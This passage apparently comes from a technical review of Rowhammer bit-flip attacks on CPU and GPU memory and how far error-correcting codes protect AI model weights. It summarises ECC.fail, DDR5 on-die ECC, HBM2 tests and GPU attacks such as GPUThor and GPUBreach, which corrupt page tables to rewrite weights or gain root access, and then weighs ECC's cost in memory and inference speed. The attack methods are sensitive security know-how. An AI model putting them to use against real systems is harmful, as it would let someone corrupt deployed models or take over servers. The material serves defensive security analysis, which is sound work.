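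To show what an attacker could gain, Kamadan and colleagues targeted public keys for RSA, a widely used system for digital signatures. An RSA public key contains the product of two large primes, and RSA is secure because that product is hard to factor. After a few bits change, the number is often a product of several smaller primes and much easier to factor. The attacker can then compute a private key that matches the altered public key. The team attacked 1,024-bit keys and factored some of the altered numbers in under 100 seconds and others in up to 55 minutes. The server then accepted signatures that were not made with the original private key. Their conference slides give an average of about ten hours to break the signatures.

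The team reported the attack to Intel in January 2025. In April they told ASRock, which made the test server's motherboard, that modified firmware could switch ECC off on its boards. Both companies considered the matter out of scope. The results cover only Hynix memory with two generations of Intel server processors. Kamadan and colleagues expect other processor makers to use quite different codes, and they left memory from Samsung and Micron to future work.

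### What carries over to model weights

Neither team attacked a neural network. Their results matter most for models that run on a CPU and for weight files in the page cache, because both are in the server's main memory. An attacker would need two weak cells in the same 64-byte line, in different chips and in positions that match one of the 275 pairs. Both cells would have to hold values that can flip. A third flip elsewhere in the line could stop the machine.

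The attacker would also have to accept all four changed bits, and the code determines their positions. In the example from the memory bus, if the line held FP16 weights and the code's bit numbers followed the order of the data, the four changes would fall in four different weights. One would be in an exponent bit and would multiply its weight by 16, while the other three would shift their weights by less than 2%. If the line held 8-bit weights instead, four of them would each move by 16 steps out of 256. These changes are much smaller than those caused by flipping a top bit, although other pairs may reach more damaging positions.

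By a rough calculation for the five modules with the most usable pairs, ECC cuts the number of pages in which an attacker can flip a particular bit from about 530 per gigabyte to about one. With ECC off, these modules averaged about 132 flips per row, which makes a given bit position flippable in about 530 of the 262,144 four-kilobyte pages in a gigabyte. With ECC on, they have about 8,500 usable pairs per gigabyte. If these are spread evenly over the 64 lines of a page, about 134 pages have a usable pair in any given line. Each pair changes only four of the line's 576 bits, so the pair would include the attacker's chosen bit in only about one of those pages.

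Finding that page could take a long time. Kamadan and colleagues' attack spent about 35 minutes on each row, and at that rate searching a full gigabyte would take nearly nine years. A search for one particular pair would be faster, but they did not measure how long it would take. The 2.5-hour average is the time to find any visible flip, anywhere in memory. An untargeted flip like this is more useful against floating-point models, which it can often damage, than against 8-bit models, which DeepHammer needed two or more chosen flips to damage. With Intel's code, each chosen flip would need its own suitable pair and would usually come with three unwanted changes.

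The ROBBIN backdoor attack showed that an attacker can plan for unwanted changes if they are predictable. Intel's decoder makes changes that follow from its error-correcting code, so an attacker could in principle plan for those too. However, the ROBBIN tests used two image classifiers on a data set of very small pictures, and did not include finding pairs of flips that get past a server's ECC.

No one has shown that existing attacks on weights can be combined with ECC.fail. The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025) describes ECC.fail alongside OneFlip, a separate attack that alters a model's behaviour by flipping a single weight bit, but ECC.fail's usable pairs change four bits. A server busy answering requests may also behave more like the one running the benchmark, where half the attacks ended in a crash. A crash clears the page cache, and the server then reloads its weights from the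 undamaged file on disk.

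## Does error correction inside the memory chip stop induced flips?

ECCploit and ECC.fail defeated error-correcting codes that the processor's memory controller applies. DDR5, the generation of CPU memory after DDR4, adds another code inside each memory chip. This on-die ECC corrects a single wrong bit before the data leaves the chip, so an attacker has to flip at least two bits in the same small block. Researchers have done this on DDR5. For HBM (high-bandwidth memory), the stacked memory in most AI accelerators, the clearest evidence comes from chips on test boards, not from working GPUs.

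### A code for weak cells

Manufacturers had long replaced defective rows and columns with spares. Patel, Kim and colleagues (2020) explain in *Bit-Exact ECC Recovery (BEER)* that manufacturers added on-die ECC when random single-bit errors became too common for spares alone to handle.

The DDR5 code suits that purpose. *Improving Memory Reliability by Bounding DRAM Faults* (Criss, Bains and colleagues, 2020) describes how each chip adds 8 check bits to every 128 bits of data, making a 136-bit code word. A code of that size can have a distance of at most 3, so it corrects any single flip but can mistake two flips for one. *HARP* (2021) notes that stronger codes are unlikely in chips that have to respond quickly.

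The chip sends the corrected value to the processor but leaves the wrong bit in its cells. According to Criss and colleagues, the DDR5 specification rules out writing corrections back during reads. The controller won't repair the cell either, because the data it receives is already correct.

Writing new data would replace the flipped bit, but a running model's weights don't change, so the error stays in memory until scrubbing corrects it. Rooney and Koyle, in *Micron® DDR5 SDRAM*, describe a scrubbing function that reads each block inside the chip, corrects it and writes the result back, with a full pass recommended every 24 hours. An attacker who has flipped one bit in a block may therefore have most of a day to flip a second.

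### When two flips become three

Removing bit 0 and the check on the whole word's parity turns the eight-bit code from the earlier example into a distance-3 code. The remaining bits are numbered 1 to 7, and the syndrome of a single flip is the flipped bit's number in binary.

For the data 1100, the code word is now 0111100. Suppose hammering flips bits 5 and 6. The syndrome is the sum of their columns, in arithmetic where $1+1=0$:

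$$101 + 110 = 011.$$

This is 3 in binary, so the decoder flips bit 3, which was correct, and returns the data 0010. Three of the four data bits are now wrong. The eight-bit code reported the same two flips as an uncorrectable error.

In the DDR5 code, roughly half of all double flips should lead to a wrong repair. Eight check bits give 255 nonzero syndromes. Two flips can't produce the column of either flipped bit, which leaves 253 possible syndromes, and 134 of these match one of the other bits in the code word. The exact share depends on which columns the manufacturer chose. If the syndrome matches no bit, the decoder detects an error, but Criss and colleagues explain that a DDR5 chip sends the controller no signal. It passes on the data with both errors.

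The controller may then apply its own code. If that code is SECDED, it detects two wrong bits in one of its words, but three wrong bits will more likely than not lead to a wrong repair. On-die ECC can therefore turn a detected error into silent data corruption, a danger that Patel and colleagues also describe.

Chipkill-class codes handle these errors better, because the third wrong bit, added by the on-die decoder, is always in the same chip as the first two. But on DDR5 they need two check chips for every eight data chips, an overhead of 25%. Criss and colleagues at Intel, Microsoft and SK Hynix report that cloud companies were moving to cheaper modules that have just one. With one check chip, the controller can correct errors in only half of a chip's data lines. It can repair two flips in the same half, unless the on-die decoder adds a third in the other half.

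They choose the on-die code's columns so that a wrong repair lands either close to the flips that caused it or on a check bit, which never leaves the chip. Rooney and Koyle describe a related design at Micron that steers the wrong repair away from the half of the block that holds the two flips. Both designs are meant for faults that cause errors close together. But hammering can flip bits anywhere in a block, including check bits, and Criss and colleagues show that flipped check bits can cause a wrong repair at any position.

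On-die ECC does block some attacks. ECC.fail needed only one flip in each of two chips, and on DDR5 each chip would have corrected its own flip. *Revisiting RowHammer* (2020) gives an idea of how much harder on-die ECC makes an attack. The study hammered chips without on-die ECC and calculated how many activations would have caused the first error if a code had corrected one flip in every 64-bit word. In DDR4 chips, the code would have raised that number by a factor of up to 2.78.

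### Fewer warnings

The ECC.fail attack left corrected errors in the server's logs. On DDR5, an attacker could cause many single-bit flips while searching for a block with two weak cells, and none would appear in the logs. The first visible sign might be a crash or wrong data.

The chip's scrub function provides a limited substitute. Rooney and Koyle explain that after each full pass, the chip reports how many errors it corrected and which row had the most, but only if the numbers exceed a minimum. With one pass a day, this warning can come many hours after the attack, and a small number of flips may never be reported. Criss and colleagues suggest using the function only to count errors and having the controller do the scrubbing, because a wrong repair that the chip writes back becomes permanent.

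On-die ECC also hides lone flips from the attacker, who doesn't know the manufacturer's code. But keeping the code secret gives little protection. Patel and colleagues worked out the codes of 80 LPDDR4 chips from three manufacturers by causing errors and studying those still visible from outside the chip. Chips of the same model appeared to share a code, so an attacker could buy one and learn the code from it. The team also built a tool that uses a known code to infer where the hidden errors are. They caused errors by withholding refresh, not by hammering, but the decoder responds the same way to both.

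### Flips measured in DDR5

LPDDR4 had the lowest threshold in Lin and colleagues' comparison, even though the LPDDR4 chips tested in *Revisiting RowHammer* already had on-die ECC. Gloor, Jattke and Razavi made the first such measurements for DDR5 in *REFault*. They placed a circuit board between a desktop computer and its memory to suppress refresh commands for 10 milliseconds at a time. This also disabled the chips' targeted refresh, but on-die ECC was still present.

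They tested 128 rows on each of two 16-gigabyte modules made in 2022, one with Samsung chips and the other with Micron chips. Both had their first flips after 16,000 activations of each of two aggressor rows. The averages were 22,000 activations for Samsung and 21,000 for Micron. These counts are for flips that got past the on-die code. That normally takes at least two flips in the same block, so the first cells had probably failed after fewer activations.

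Gloor and colleagues found no flips in chips from the third major manufacturer, but they could hammer those chips from only one side, with up to 90,000 activations. They couldn't tell whether on-die ECC had hidden the flips, the chips had a higher threshold for flips, or their setup was at fault.

They conclude that DDR5 cells are no harder to disturb than DDR4 cells, and that DDR5 resists attacks better because its other defences have improved. Jattke (2025) reaches the same conclusion in *System-level Evaluation of Advanced Rowhammer Attacks on Deployed Mitigations*.

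Because these tests suppressed refresh, they could not show whether an ordinary computer is open to attack. Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026) settled that question for one manufacturer in *Phoenix*. They caused flips on all 15 SK Hynix DDR5 devices they tested and took over a production computer with default settings. The Hacker News quotes them as saying they had "proved that on-die ECC does not stop RowHammer".

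Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* points out that current ECC schemes were not designed for security and can't detect errors reliably. Intel's *Rowhammer: Whose Issue to Mitigate?* (2026) advises treating on-die ECC as one layer among several, partly because defences inside a chip are hard for outsiders to check.

### HBM2 on a test board

In *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory*, Olgun, Osseiran and colleagues (2023) hammered six HBM2 stacks on boards that let them control the memory commands directly. They switched ECC off and sent no refresh commands, which also disabled the targeted refresh.

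Every row tested had flips. The most vulnerable row needed 14,531 activations of each of its two neighbours before a bit flipped, and the minimums for the other five stacks were between 15,500 and 18,087. These thresholds are close to those of the DDR5 modules. Leaving rows open for longer greatly lowered the threshold. In one set of rows, the average fell from 83,689 with the shortest opening time to 376 when each activation lasted 35.1 microseconds, the longest the HBM2 standard allows.

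The flips were also dense, with 247 among the 8,192 bits of the worst row. In one stack, about 975,000 of some 18 million 64-bit words had more than two flips, and one word had 16. SECDED catches many patterns of more than two flips, but with so many words some would get through. Olgun and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they write that SECDED would not detect errors in such words.

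Their data also allow a rough estimate of how much a code like DDR5's would help. On average, causing ten flips in a single memory row took less than twice as many activations as causing the first. A row of this size would contain 64 blocks of 128 bits. If ten flips fall at random among 64 blocks, the chance that at least two share a block is about 52%. So in about half of typical rows, defeating the code would take less than twice as much hammering as causing a single flip. The most vulnerable row took 1.3 milliseconds to flip, and the refresh window is 32 milliseconds, so the test board left plenty of time for the extra hammering.

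The team found an undocumented form of targeted refresh in one stack. They bypassed it and caused flips while sending refresh commands at the normal rate. This test was closer to real use, but they still controlled the memory directly.

### HBM and GDDR7 in accelerators

An attacker on a working GPU can only run programs, and the GPU's controller determines which commands reach the memory and when. Lin and colleagues' A100 test is therefore a better guide to what such an attacker can do. It found no flips in HBM2e, a later version of HBM2.

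Accelerators have since moved to HBM3 and newer memory, so the HBM2 thresholds can't be applied to them directly. The newer cells may be easier or harder to disturb, and their error-correcting codes may be stronger. Olgun and colleagues discuss a design proposed for HBM3 that treats groups of neighbouring bits, such as 16 in a row, as symbols and repairs one faulty symbol. They expect that this design alone would not be enough against hammering, because the flips usually fall in several symbols.

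None of these measurements supports the common claim that on-die ECC makes newer accelerators safe. On-die ECC is only one possible explanation for the A100 result, and flips got through in DDR5, which certainly had on-die ECC. A particular accelerator may well be impossible to attack in practice, but showing that on-die ECC is the reason would take a test that separates its effect from those of refresh and the GPU's controller.

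For GDDR memory, used on many workstation and gaming cards, it is not always clear whether a given chip has on-die ECC. *Types of DRAM faults*, a page on a personal website, lists GDDR6 among the types that support it, yet GPUHammer flipped bits in the A6000's GDDR6. The newer GDDR7 standard, which the industry body JEDEC published in 2024, includes on-die ECC that can report errors as they happen. A GPU that used those reports would have the early warning that DDR5 lacks. But reporting errors does not let the code repair more flips, so GDDR7's resistance to hammering still depends on its cells and its other defences.

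Hammering can cause damage even when ECC catches every flip. Olgun and colleagues point out that systems such as GPUs retire memory pages that produce too many errors. An attacker who keeps causing errors could make a GPU retire pages faster than its designers expected, which would shorten its working life and raise maintenance costs.

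## How well does ECC protect weights held in GPU memory?

After GPUHammer, NVIDIA advised users to turn on ECC, and for about a year no published attack on its GPUs got past it. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then took full control of a computer through a GPU that had ECC on. But flipping one chosen weight bit on such a GPU is still extremely hard. The greater danger comes from flips in the GPU's page tables, which can let an attacker rewrite weights without hammering them.

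### Why ECC stopped the first attacks

Four attacks came before GPUThor. The eight flips in GPUHammer were all single-bit errors and came to about 16 per gigabyte of memory.

Three more teams published results in 2026. In *GPUBreach*, by Lin, Yan and colleagues, the rate on an A6000 rose to about 45 flips per gigabyte. *GeForge*, by Wan, Guo and colleagues, reported over 1,100 flips on an RTX 3060, a common desktop card, but only about 18 per gigabyte on an A6000. *GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, reported the first large survey, which caused flips on 16 of 17 A6000 cards at rates from 233 to 4,051 per gigabyte, with an average of 1,032.

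ECC on these cards appears to correct one flip in each 16-byte block, so an attacker needs at least two in the same block. If $n$ flippable cells are scattered at random over $N$ blocks, the expected numbers of blocks with two and three of them are about

$$\frac{n^2}{2N} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{n^3}{6N^2}.$$

A gigabyte has about 67 million such blocks. At GPUHammer's rate, the chance of at least one double flip on a 48-gigabyte card is about 1 in 11,000. At GDDRHammer's average rate, the formula gives an expected 0.4 double flips per card, and about six on the worst card. ECC should have reported those six as errors instead of passing on wrong data, but the safety margin was already shrinking. The Hacker News (2026) quotes the GPUBreach researchers' warning that more than two flips could cause silent corruption.

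### More flips from the same memory

Earlier GPU attacks evaded the memory chips' targeted refresh by opening many decoy rows, which left few activations for the aggressor rows. GPUThor, by Lin and colleagues, activates the aggressors about 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer did while still avoiding that refresh.

The most sensitive cells needed between 12,300 and 15,800 activations to flip, depending on the card. This is about as many as in GPUHammer, so the cells were no weaker than before. Many more cells flipped because there were more activations between refreshes.

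The team tested four NVIDIA Ampere workstation cards with GDDR6 memory. They hammered four banks on each card for a day per bank, with ECC off. The table compares the number of double and triple flips they found in 16-byte blocks with the number expected if flips were scattered at random.

| Card | Flips per GB | Double flips per bank, predicted | Double flips per bank, found | Triple flips in four banks, predicted | Triple flips in four banks, found |
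|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 12 | 5 to 26 | 0.03 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 66 | 40 to 137 | 0.5 | 2 |
| RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 2.6 | 0 to 6 | 0.004 | 0 |
| RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 2.5 | 1 to 6 | 0.004 | 0 |

Across all 16 banks, the formula predicts about 335 double flips, and the team found 387. The density of flips therefore explains most of the double flips, and flips show no strong tendency to cluster.

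Doubling the number of flippable cells multiplies double flips by four and triple flips by eight, which is why ECC became less effective so quickly. GPUThor found roughly 150 times as many flips per gigabyte on an A6000 as GDDRHammer had reported for its main test card, which raises the expected number of double flips by a factor of more than 20,000.

### What happened with ECC on

The team could enable ECC only on the A6000, because the other three GPUs were in cloud machines whose provider didn't allow it. Hammering four banks of the A6000 caused 94 detected uncorrectable errors and one silent data corruption.

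The silent case was a miscorrection of the kind expected from SECDED. After three flips in one block, the decoder flipped a fourth bit that had been correct. The GPU recorded a successful correction, and the program continued with four wrong bits.

A detected error on these cards stops every program on the GPU, which then needs a reset. The attack caused about one such error an hour on the A6000, and Lin and colleagues estimate that it would cause one every 20 minutes on the A5000. Using a repair time of 0.3 hours from a study of cloud GPUs, they calculate that an attacker could keep an A6000 server out of service 22.7% of the time. This would interrupt a model service but not permanently change the model, because the weights reload from a copy outside the GPU.

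But the GPU doesn't stop at once, so programs already running on it continue for about 10 milliseconds and can use the damaged data. In the 94 detected cases, the data they received had 2 to 13 wrong bits, with an average of about five, because the decoder had often added wrong repairs to the original flips.

Damaged weights would do little harm in ten milliseconds, because the CPU can't give the GPU new work during that time. Few wrong answers, if any, would reach a user before the crash. An attacker who has changed a page table can do much more in the same time.

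Attackers could also find the weak cells despite ECC, by measuring timing. On the CPUs that ECCploit and ECC.fail attacked, a corrected read took longer than a normal one. Individual reads on the GPU showed no such delay, but the GPU reported each correction to the driver. This increased the running time of the team's test program from 4.5 to 7.6 milliseconds, a difference that an ordinary user can measure.

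### What code does NVIDIA use?

NVIDIA has not published the error-correcting code for its GDDR6 cards. In GPUThor, Lin and colleagues draw on earlier analysis suggesting that the GPU stores 2 bytes of check bits for every 32 bytes of data. In their tests, every detected error had at least two flips within 32 bytes, but ECC sometimes corrected two flips in the same 32 bytes. They conclude that each 16-byte half has its own SECDED code, with 8 check bits for 128 data bits.

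Full SECDED on 128 data bits needs nine check bits. With only eight, the decoder will mistake some double flips for single ones.

Careful design can reduce those mistakes but not remove them. The parity-check matrix for a 136-bit word needs 136 different columns, but only 128 different columns have an odd number of 1s, so at least eight must have an even number. Even in a good arrangement with exactly eight, 1,536 of the 9,180 possible pairs of flips, or 17%, look like a single flip. If the A6000 used such a code, 94 detected double flips should have come with about 19 silent ones. The team reported no silent double flips, and their one silent error involved three flips.

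The number of detected errors also raises doubts about separate codes for each 16-byte block. With ECC off, the team had found 53 double flips in 16-byte blocks on this card and 102 in 32-byte blocks. The 94 errors detected with ECC on are closer to the 32-byte count. This is weaker evidence, because the two campaigns may have covered different cells, and flips in the check bits add to the total when ECC is on.

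A single code that uses all 16 check bits for the whole 32 bytes might fit better. It would have 65,536 possible syndromes and need 18,769 of them to identify no error, any single flip, or one flip in each half, leaving the rest to detect other errors. This count doesn't prove that such a code exists, and no public description confirms that NVIDIA uses one. A textbook SECDED decoder also doesn't explain the detected errors with up to 13 wrong bits, because it changes at most one bit per word.

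The code corrects one flip in a 16-byte half, usually detects two and can miss three. How often it misses three is unknown, because one example is too few to estimate a rate.

### The odds for one chosen weight bit

With ECC off, GPUThor's rate implies about 5.5 million flippable cells on a 48-gigabyte A6000. With ECC on, a lasting silent change requires three flippable cells in the same block. If these cells are scattered at random, there would be about 0.06 such blocks per gigabyte, or 2.7 on the whole card. If the decoder miscorrects all of these blocks, each ends up with four wrong bits. An attacker could then silently change about 11 bits on the card, about half a million times fewer than with ECC off.

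The attacker must then place the chosen weight bit on one of those 11 positions. NVIDIA's driver normally hands out GPU memory in 2-megabyte pages, each with about 16.8 million bits. Suppose the attacker can choose which physical page holds the weight but can't shift it within the page. With ECC off, there is about a 28% chance that some page on the card has a flippable cell at the required position. With ECC on, the chance that one of the 11 bits is at that position is about one in 1.6 million.

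These odds assume that flips are scattered at random, but the team found a triple flip in half a gigabyte, where the formula predicts only 0.03 triple flips. Even if every half gigabyte had one, the chance would be about one in 44,000. The flip would also come with three other changes, probably in nearby weights. A targeted attack that needs several chosen flips in an 8-bit model looks hopeless by this route.

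Floating-point models are more exposed because an attacker doesn't have to target a particular weight. A 16-byte block holds eight FP16 weights. If four of its bits flip at random, there is a 23% chance that at least one is the top exponent bit of a weight, and flipping that bit can ruin a model. The A5000 is at greater risk than the A6000, since its flip rate implies about 48 blocks with triple flips on a full 24-gigabyte card. No one has yet used such a flip to damage a model with ECC on, and an attacker would still need the model's weights to be stored in one of those blocks.

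### Attacking page tables instead

NVIDIA GPUs keep page tables, which translate each program's addresses to physical memory, in the same DRAM as other data. GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge exploited this.

An entry in a page table contains the number of a physical page. If a bit flip changes that number, one of the attacker's addresses leads to a different page. The attacker arranges memory so that this page holds another of the attacker's page tables, which a program should never be able to write to. The attacker can then edit that table to make an address lead anywhere in GPU memory. GDDRHammer and GPUBreach changed an entry that points to data, while GeForge changed one in the level above, which points to a table.

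The attack needs a flip in the right part of a page-table entry, but the flippable cell doesn't have to be near the weights. In GDDRHammer, Hu and colleagues could use 9.2% of the flips they found. After selecting a flip, they took 63 seconds on average to gain control of both GPU and host memory.

ECC can't protect weights once an attacker has changed the page table. It detects data that don't match their check bits, but the attacker can now change weights with ordinary writes. The memory controller computes new check bits for each new value, so a malicious weight passes the ECC check just as the original did. The attacker can also flip any number of bits, in either direction, and restore the old values later.

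An attacker can also destroy a model's accuracy without changing its weights. In GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues altered one branch instruction in the GPU's copy of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix calculations. The accuracy of five image classifiers fell from 57–80% to about 0.1%, while their running times changed by less than 7%. A checksum of the weights would not have detected the change. The team also read a language model's weights from the memory of a running server.

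Page-table entries can also refer to host memory. An IOMMU, hardware that limits which host memory the GPU can reach, blocks direct access through these entries. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that GDDRHammer and GeForge work only with the IOMMU off, which is the default BIOS setting. GPUBreach also works with the IOMMU on. NVIDIA's driver shares some host memory with the GPU and trusts messages that the GPU's management hardware writes there. GPUBreach forges such a message to make the driver overwrite protected memory, which gives the attacker administrator (root) access to the machine.

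### From one bad block to root access

GPUBreach works only with ECC disabled, and lists ECC among the settings that stop the attack. GPUThor works even with ECC enabled, by using double and triple bit flips in page tables.

The silent triple flip changed a page number without crashing the GPU, which let the team follow GPUBreach's method to gain root access, even with the IOMMU on.

Double flips are far more common, but the attacker has only 10 milliseconds to act before the GPU stops. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 changed a page number in a way the attack could use. The program can't request new memory after the error, so the team had to predict where the damaged entry would point and place a page table there beforehand. On a machine with the IOMMU off, the final steps took less than a millisecond, and the attacker kept root access after the GPU crashed. With the IOMMU on, GPUBreach's longer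 method took too long to finish before the GPU stopped.

With ECC on, finding suitable cells on the A6000 took about four days, and the attack itself took less than two minutes. With ECC off, the same team needed only 1.1 minutes for both steps. They tested one card in a single-user computer, where GPU memory layout is easier to predict than on a shared cloud machine. Lin and colleagues also assumed that the attacker could learn certain kernel addresses by other means.

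For the owner of a model, an attacker with root access is worse than any bit flip in a weight. A restart normally fixes a damaged GPU copy by reloading the weights from disk, but an attacker with root access can change the model file there, so the restart loads the altered weights.

### Cards that showed no flips

GPUThor's results don't extend to every NVIDIA card. Lin and colleagues found no flips on these:

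- GDDR6: the laptop RTX 3080, A10, L4, L40 and the workstation cards of the Ada generation, which followed Ampere
- GDDR6X: the RTX 4090
- HBM2: the A30

GPUHammer found no bit flips on one A100, and Hu and colleagues later found none on eight RTX 6000 Ada cards, whose memory they list as GDDR6X. Tom's Hardware reports that tests have also failed to compromise cards with GDDR7.

These results are encouraging but fairly weak evidence of safety. GPUThor's tests covered only a gigabyte of memory on each additional card. The number of flips also depends heavily on the method used. On the same A4500, GPUHammer's method produced 19 flips and GPUThor's produced 18,756, so a card that shows no flips under current methods may show many under a later one.

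The A10 uses the same GPU design as the A4500, A5000 and A6000, all of which had bit flips, so its resistance probably comes from its memory chips or how the card manages them. Lin and colleagues suggest that some of the results may come from different versions of targeted refresh and from refresh management, which gives some GDDR6X chips extra time to refresh threatened rows.

*GPU Memory Exploits*, by the GDDRHammer and GeForge teams, suggests that on-die ECC on the A100 and H100 probably hides single bit flips but may not hide several at once. HBM3 chips can report to the memory controller whether they corrected one error, corrected several or found one they couldn't correct, so a search for weak cells may be detected on HBM3 where it could go unnoticed on DDR5.

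### Weights damaged before they reach the GPU

A GPU can receive corrupted weights even if no bits flip in its own memory. If Rowhammer changes a weight in the host's page cache and the host's ECC misses the error, the GPU's memory controller computes check bits for the wrong value, so later checks don't detect the error.

Lin and colleagues cite *PRowhammer: Propagating Bit-flips from CPU to GPU* (Shukla, Roy and colleagues, 2026) among attacks on machine-learning models. The difficulty of corrupting weights this way depends on the host's memory, not the GPU's. DeepHammer flipped chosen weight bits in the page cache of a computer without ECC, but the ECC.fail results suggest that this would be much harder on a server with ECC.

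Timing also limits the attacker, because a flip in the page cache after loading leaves the existing GPU copy unchanged. The flip can still affect the next GPU that loads the model, for example when a service adds machines to meet demand. Once the wrong value is on the GPU, replacing the damaged page in host memory doesn't repair it, and the service has to load the weights again. Systems that read weights straight from storage into GPU memory don't expose a copy in the page cache.

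## What does ECC cost in GPU memory and speed?

On an RTX A6000, ECC takes one sixteenth of the memory and slows machine-learning inference by up to 10%. On data-centre accelerators with HBM, it usually has almost no effect on memory capacity or speed. The difference depends on where the check bits are stored.

### GDDR6, HBM and GDDR7

GDDR6 chips have no separate space for the GPU's check bits, so the memory controller puts them in a reserved part of ordinary memory, as with inline ECC on low-end computers. The check bits take 2 bytes for every 32 bytes of data, or 6.25%. NVIDIA's *CUDA C++ Best Practices Guide* gives the same figure for GDDR cards in general.

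In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Different VRAM Capacity on Two RTX A6000 GPUs (PNY vs. NVIDIA)*, two cards in one machine showed 49,140 and 46,068 MiB of memory. The ECC setting caused the difference of 3,072 MiB, which is exactly one sixteenth of 48 gigabytes.

HBM2 has dedicated resources for ECC, so the check bits don't use any data capacity or bandwidth. The one exception the programming guide mentions is scattered writes, which run somewhat slower. This is likely because when a write covers only part of a code word, the controller must read the rest before it can compute new check bits.

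The release notes for NVIDIA's virtual-GPU software, which divides a card among several virtual machines, make the same distinction. When ECC is on, their formula for usable memory subtracts 64 MB per gigabyte on GPUs without HBM2 and nothing on GPUs with it. Neither the guide's statement nor this formula mentions later versions of HBM. However, NVIDIA's guidance on HBM errors lists ECC as a feature of its Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell accelerators, and very probably ECC doesn't reduce usable memory on those either.

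GDDR7 cards use on-die ECC. NVIDIA says in its white paper on Blackwell workstation cards that on-die ECC causes no slowdown and is always on in GeForce gaming cards. It advertises the full 96 GB of the professional RTX PRO 6000 as memory with ECC.

| Generation | Example | Memory | Location of check bits | Capacity lost | Speed lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere | RTX A6000 | GDDR6 | reserved part of ordinary memory | 6.25% | up to 10% in inference |
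| Ampere | A100 | HBM2e | dedicated storage | probably none | probably very little |
| Hopper | H100 | HBM3 | dedicated storage | probably none | probably very little |
| Blackwell | B100 | HBM3e | dedicated storage | probably none | probably very little |
| Blackwell | RTX PRO 6000 | GDDR7 | inside each memory chip | none | none, according to NVIDIA |

The dedicated storage adds to the cost of making the memory, and buyers presumably pay for it. On GDDR7, an owner can't measure ECC's effect on memory and speed by switching it off. In the forum thread *RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell datacentrum ECC OFF*, a user who had always disabled ECC for rendering found that the new card didn't allow it. Another user replied that the driver's ECC options appear to do nothing. In that user's experience, the driver lists ECC as off in graphics mode and on in compute mode, so a card may still be correcting errors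 when the driver lists ECC as off.

### Extra transfers

An NVIDIA GPU reads memory in 32-byte units. If it fetches check bits in the same units, one transfer brings the check bits for 16 blocks of data, or 512 bytes. A program that reads all 512 bytes in order needs 17 transfers instead of 16, which reduces its data bandwidth by 5.9%. A program that reads only one of the 16 blocks still has to fetch a full unit of check bits, so it makes two transfers instead of one. Writing a single block can take three transfers, because the controller has to write the data, read the old check bits and write them back with two bytes changed.

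A controller that keeps recently used check bits on the GPU can avoid some of this traffic. The programming guide still warns that scattered accesses, especially writes, increase ECC's overhead on GDDR cards. Model weights are close to the best case because a server reads them in long runs and doesn't write to them.

The guide estimates that ECC reduces effective bandwidth on GDDR cards by about 20%, and by more for some access patterns. *Pascal (PNY P5000)*, another forum thread, quotes an earlier NVIDIA guide that already gave the same 20% figure for Kepler, a GPU design several generations older than Ampere.

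For the A6000, GPUHammer provides direct measurements. Lin and colleagues ran NVIDIA's sample programs and MLPerf v4.1, a standard set of machine-learning benchmarks, with ECC on and off:

| Workload on the A6000 | Loss with ECC on |
|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | up to 12% |
| MLPerf inference | 3% to 10% |

The 12% loss is about twice what would be expected from perfectly sequential reads. Some of the difference may come from opening extra memory rows, because the check bits are in a separate region from the data. Inference slows by less than 12% because the GPU spends part of its time on arithmetic, which ECC doesn't slow. If ECC cut bandwidth by 12% throughout, a slowdown of 3% to 10% would mean these benchmarks spent very roughly 20% to 80% of their time waiting for memory.

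The decoder itself adds very little delay. *RangeGuard* (2026), a proposal for a stronger code, simulated an NVIDIA V100 in which every read took one clock cycle longer. Across 11 programs, average performance fell by 0.008%, and even the most memory-intensive program lost less than 0.05%. GPUs run many threads at once, so while some wait for data, others can work. Switching between threads doesn't help when the memory connection is already full, so extra transfers for check bits then slow the program down.

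### Tokens per second

Language models are particularly sensitive to bandwidth. To generate each token (a word or part of a word), a typical model has to read all of its weights. NVIDIA (2022) lists the A6000's peak bandwidth as 768 GB/s. With 24 GB of weights and one request at a time, the card can therefore produce at most

$$\frac{768}{24}=32 \text{ tokens per second.}$$

If check bits add one sixteenth to the traffic, each token requires 25.5 GB of transfers and the limit falls to about 30 tokens per second. The table also shows the effect of the larger bandwidth losses.

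| Assumption | Bandwidth left for weights | Most tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| ECC off | 768 GB/s | 32.0 |
| Check bits add one sixteenth | 723 GB/s | 30.1 |
| 12% loss, the most measured on the A6000 | 676 GB/s | 28.2 |
| 20% loss, NVIDIA's general estimate | 614 GB/s | 25.6 |

These are upper limits, since real programs rarely reach peak bandwidth and have other data to read.

The GPU's on-chip cache can't do much to reduce the traffic. The A6000 has only 6 MB of second-level cache, about one four-thousandth of the space these weights need, so the GPU has to read nearly all of them from GDDR6 again for every token. The GPU also has to read the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for each earlier token so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. This adds traffic, and the key-value cache grows as a conversation gets longer.

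Batching has a larger effect, because a server that handles several requests together can read the weights once and produce one token for each request. With 16 requests and little cached context, the limit in the example rises to 512 tokens per second without ECC and about 482 with it. ECC still lowers the limit by 5.9%, because memory remains the bottleneck.

In a large enough batch, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck instead. Suppose the weights are in FP16, so 24 GB holds 12 billion of them, and each token takes two operations per weight. A card that sustains 100 trillion operations per second would need 0.24 milliseconds of arithmetic per request. Reading the weights takes 31.3 milliseconds without ECC and 33.2 with it. Above about 140 requests, arithmetic takes longer than either, and the slowdown from ECC nearly disappears if the card can read and compute at the same time. Long conversations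 make this harder because requests share the weights but usually have separate cached contexts.

### What three gigabytes would hold

The 3 gigabytes that ECC takes from a 48-gigabyte card could hold about 1.6 billion FP16 weights, or 3.2 billion 8-bit weights. If a model only just fits with ECC off, turning ECC on would mean adding a second card, using a smaller number format or moving some of the weights to slower host memory.

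More often, the loss reduces the space for cached context. For each token, Llama 3 8B stores 2,048 FP16 numbers in each of its 32 layers, or 128 kilobytes in total. Three gigabytes would hold 24,576 tokens of context, enough for three conversations of 8,192 tokens each.

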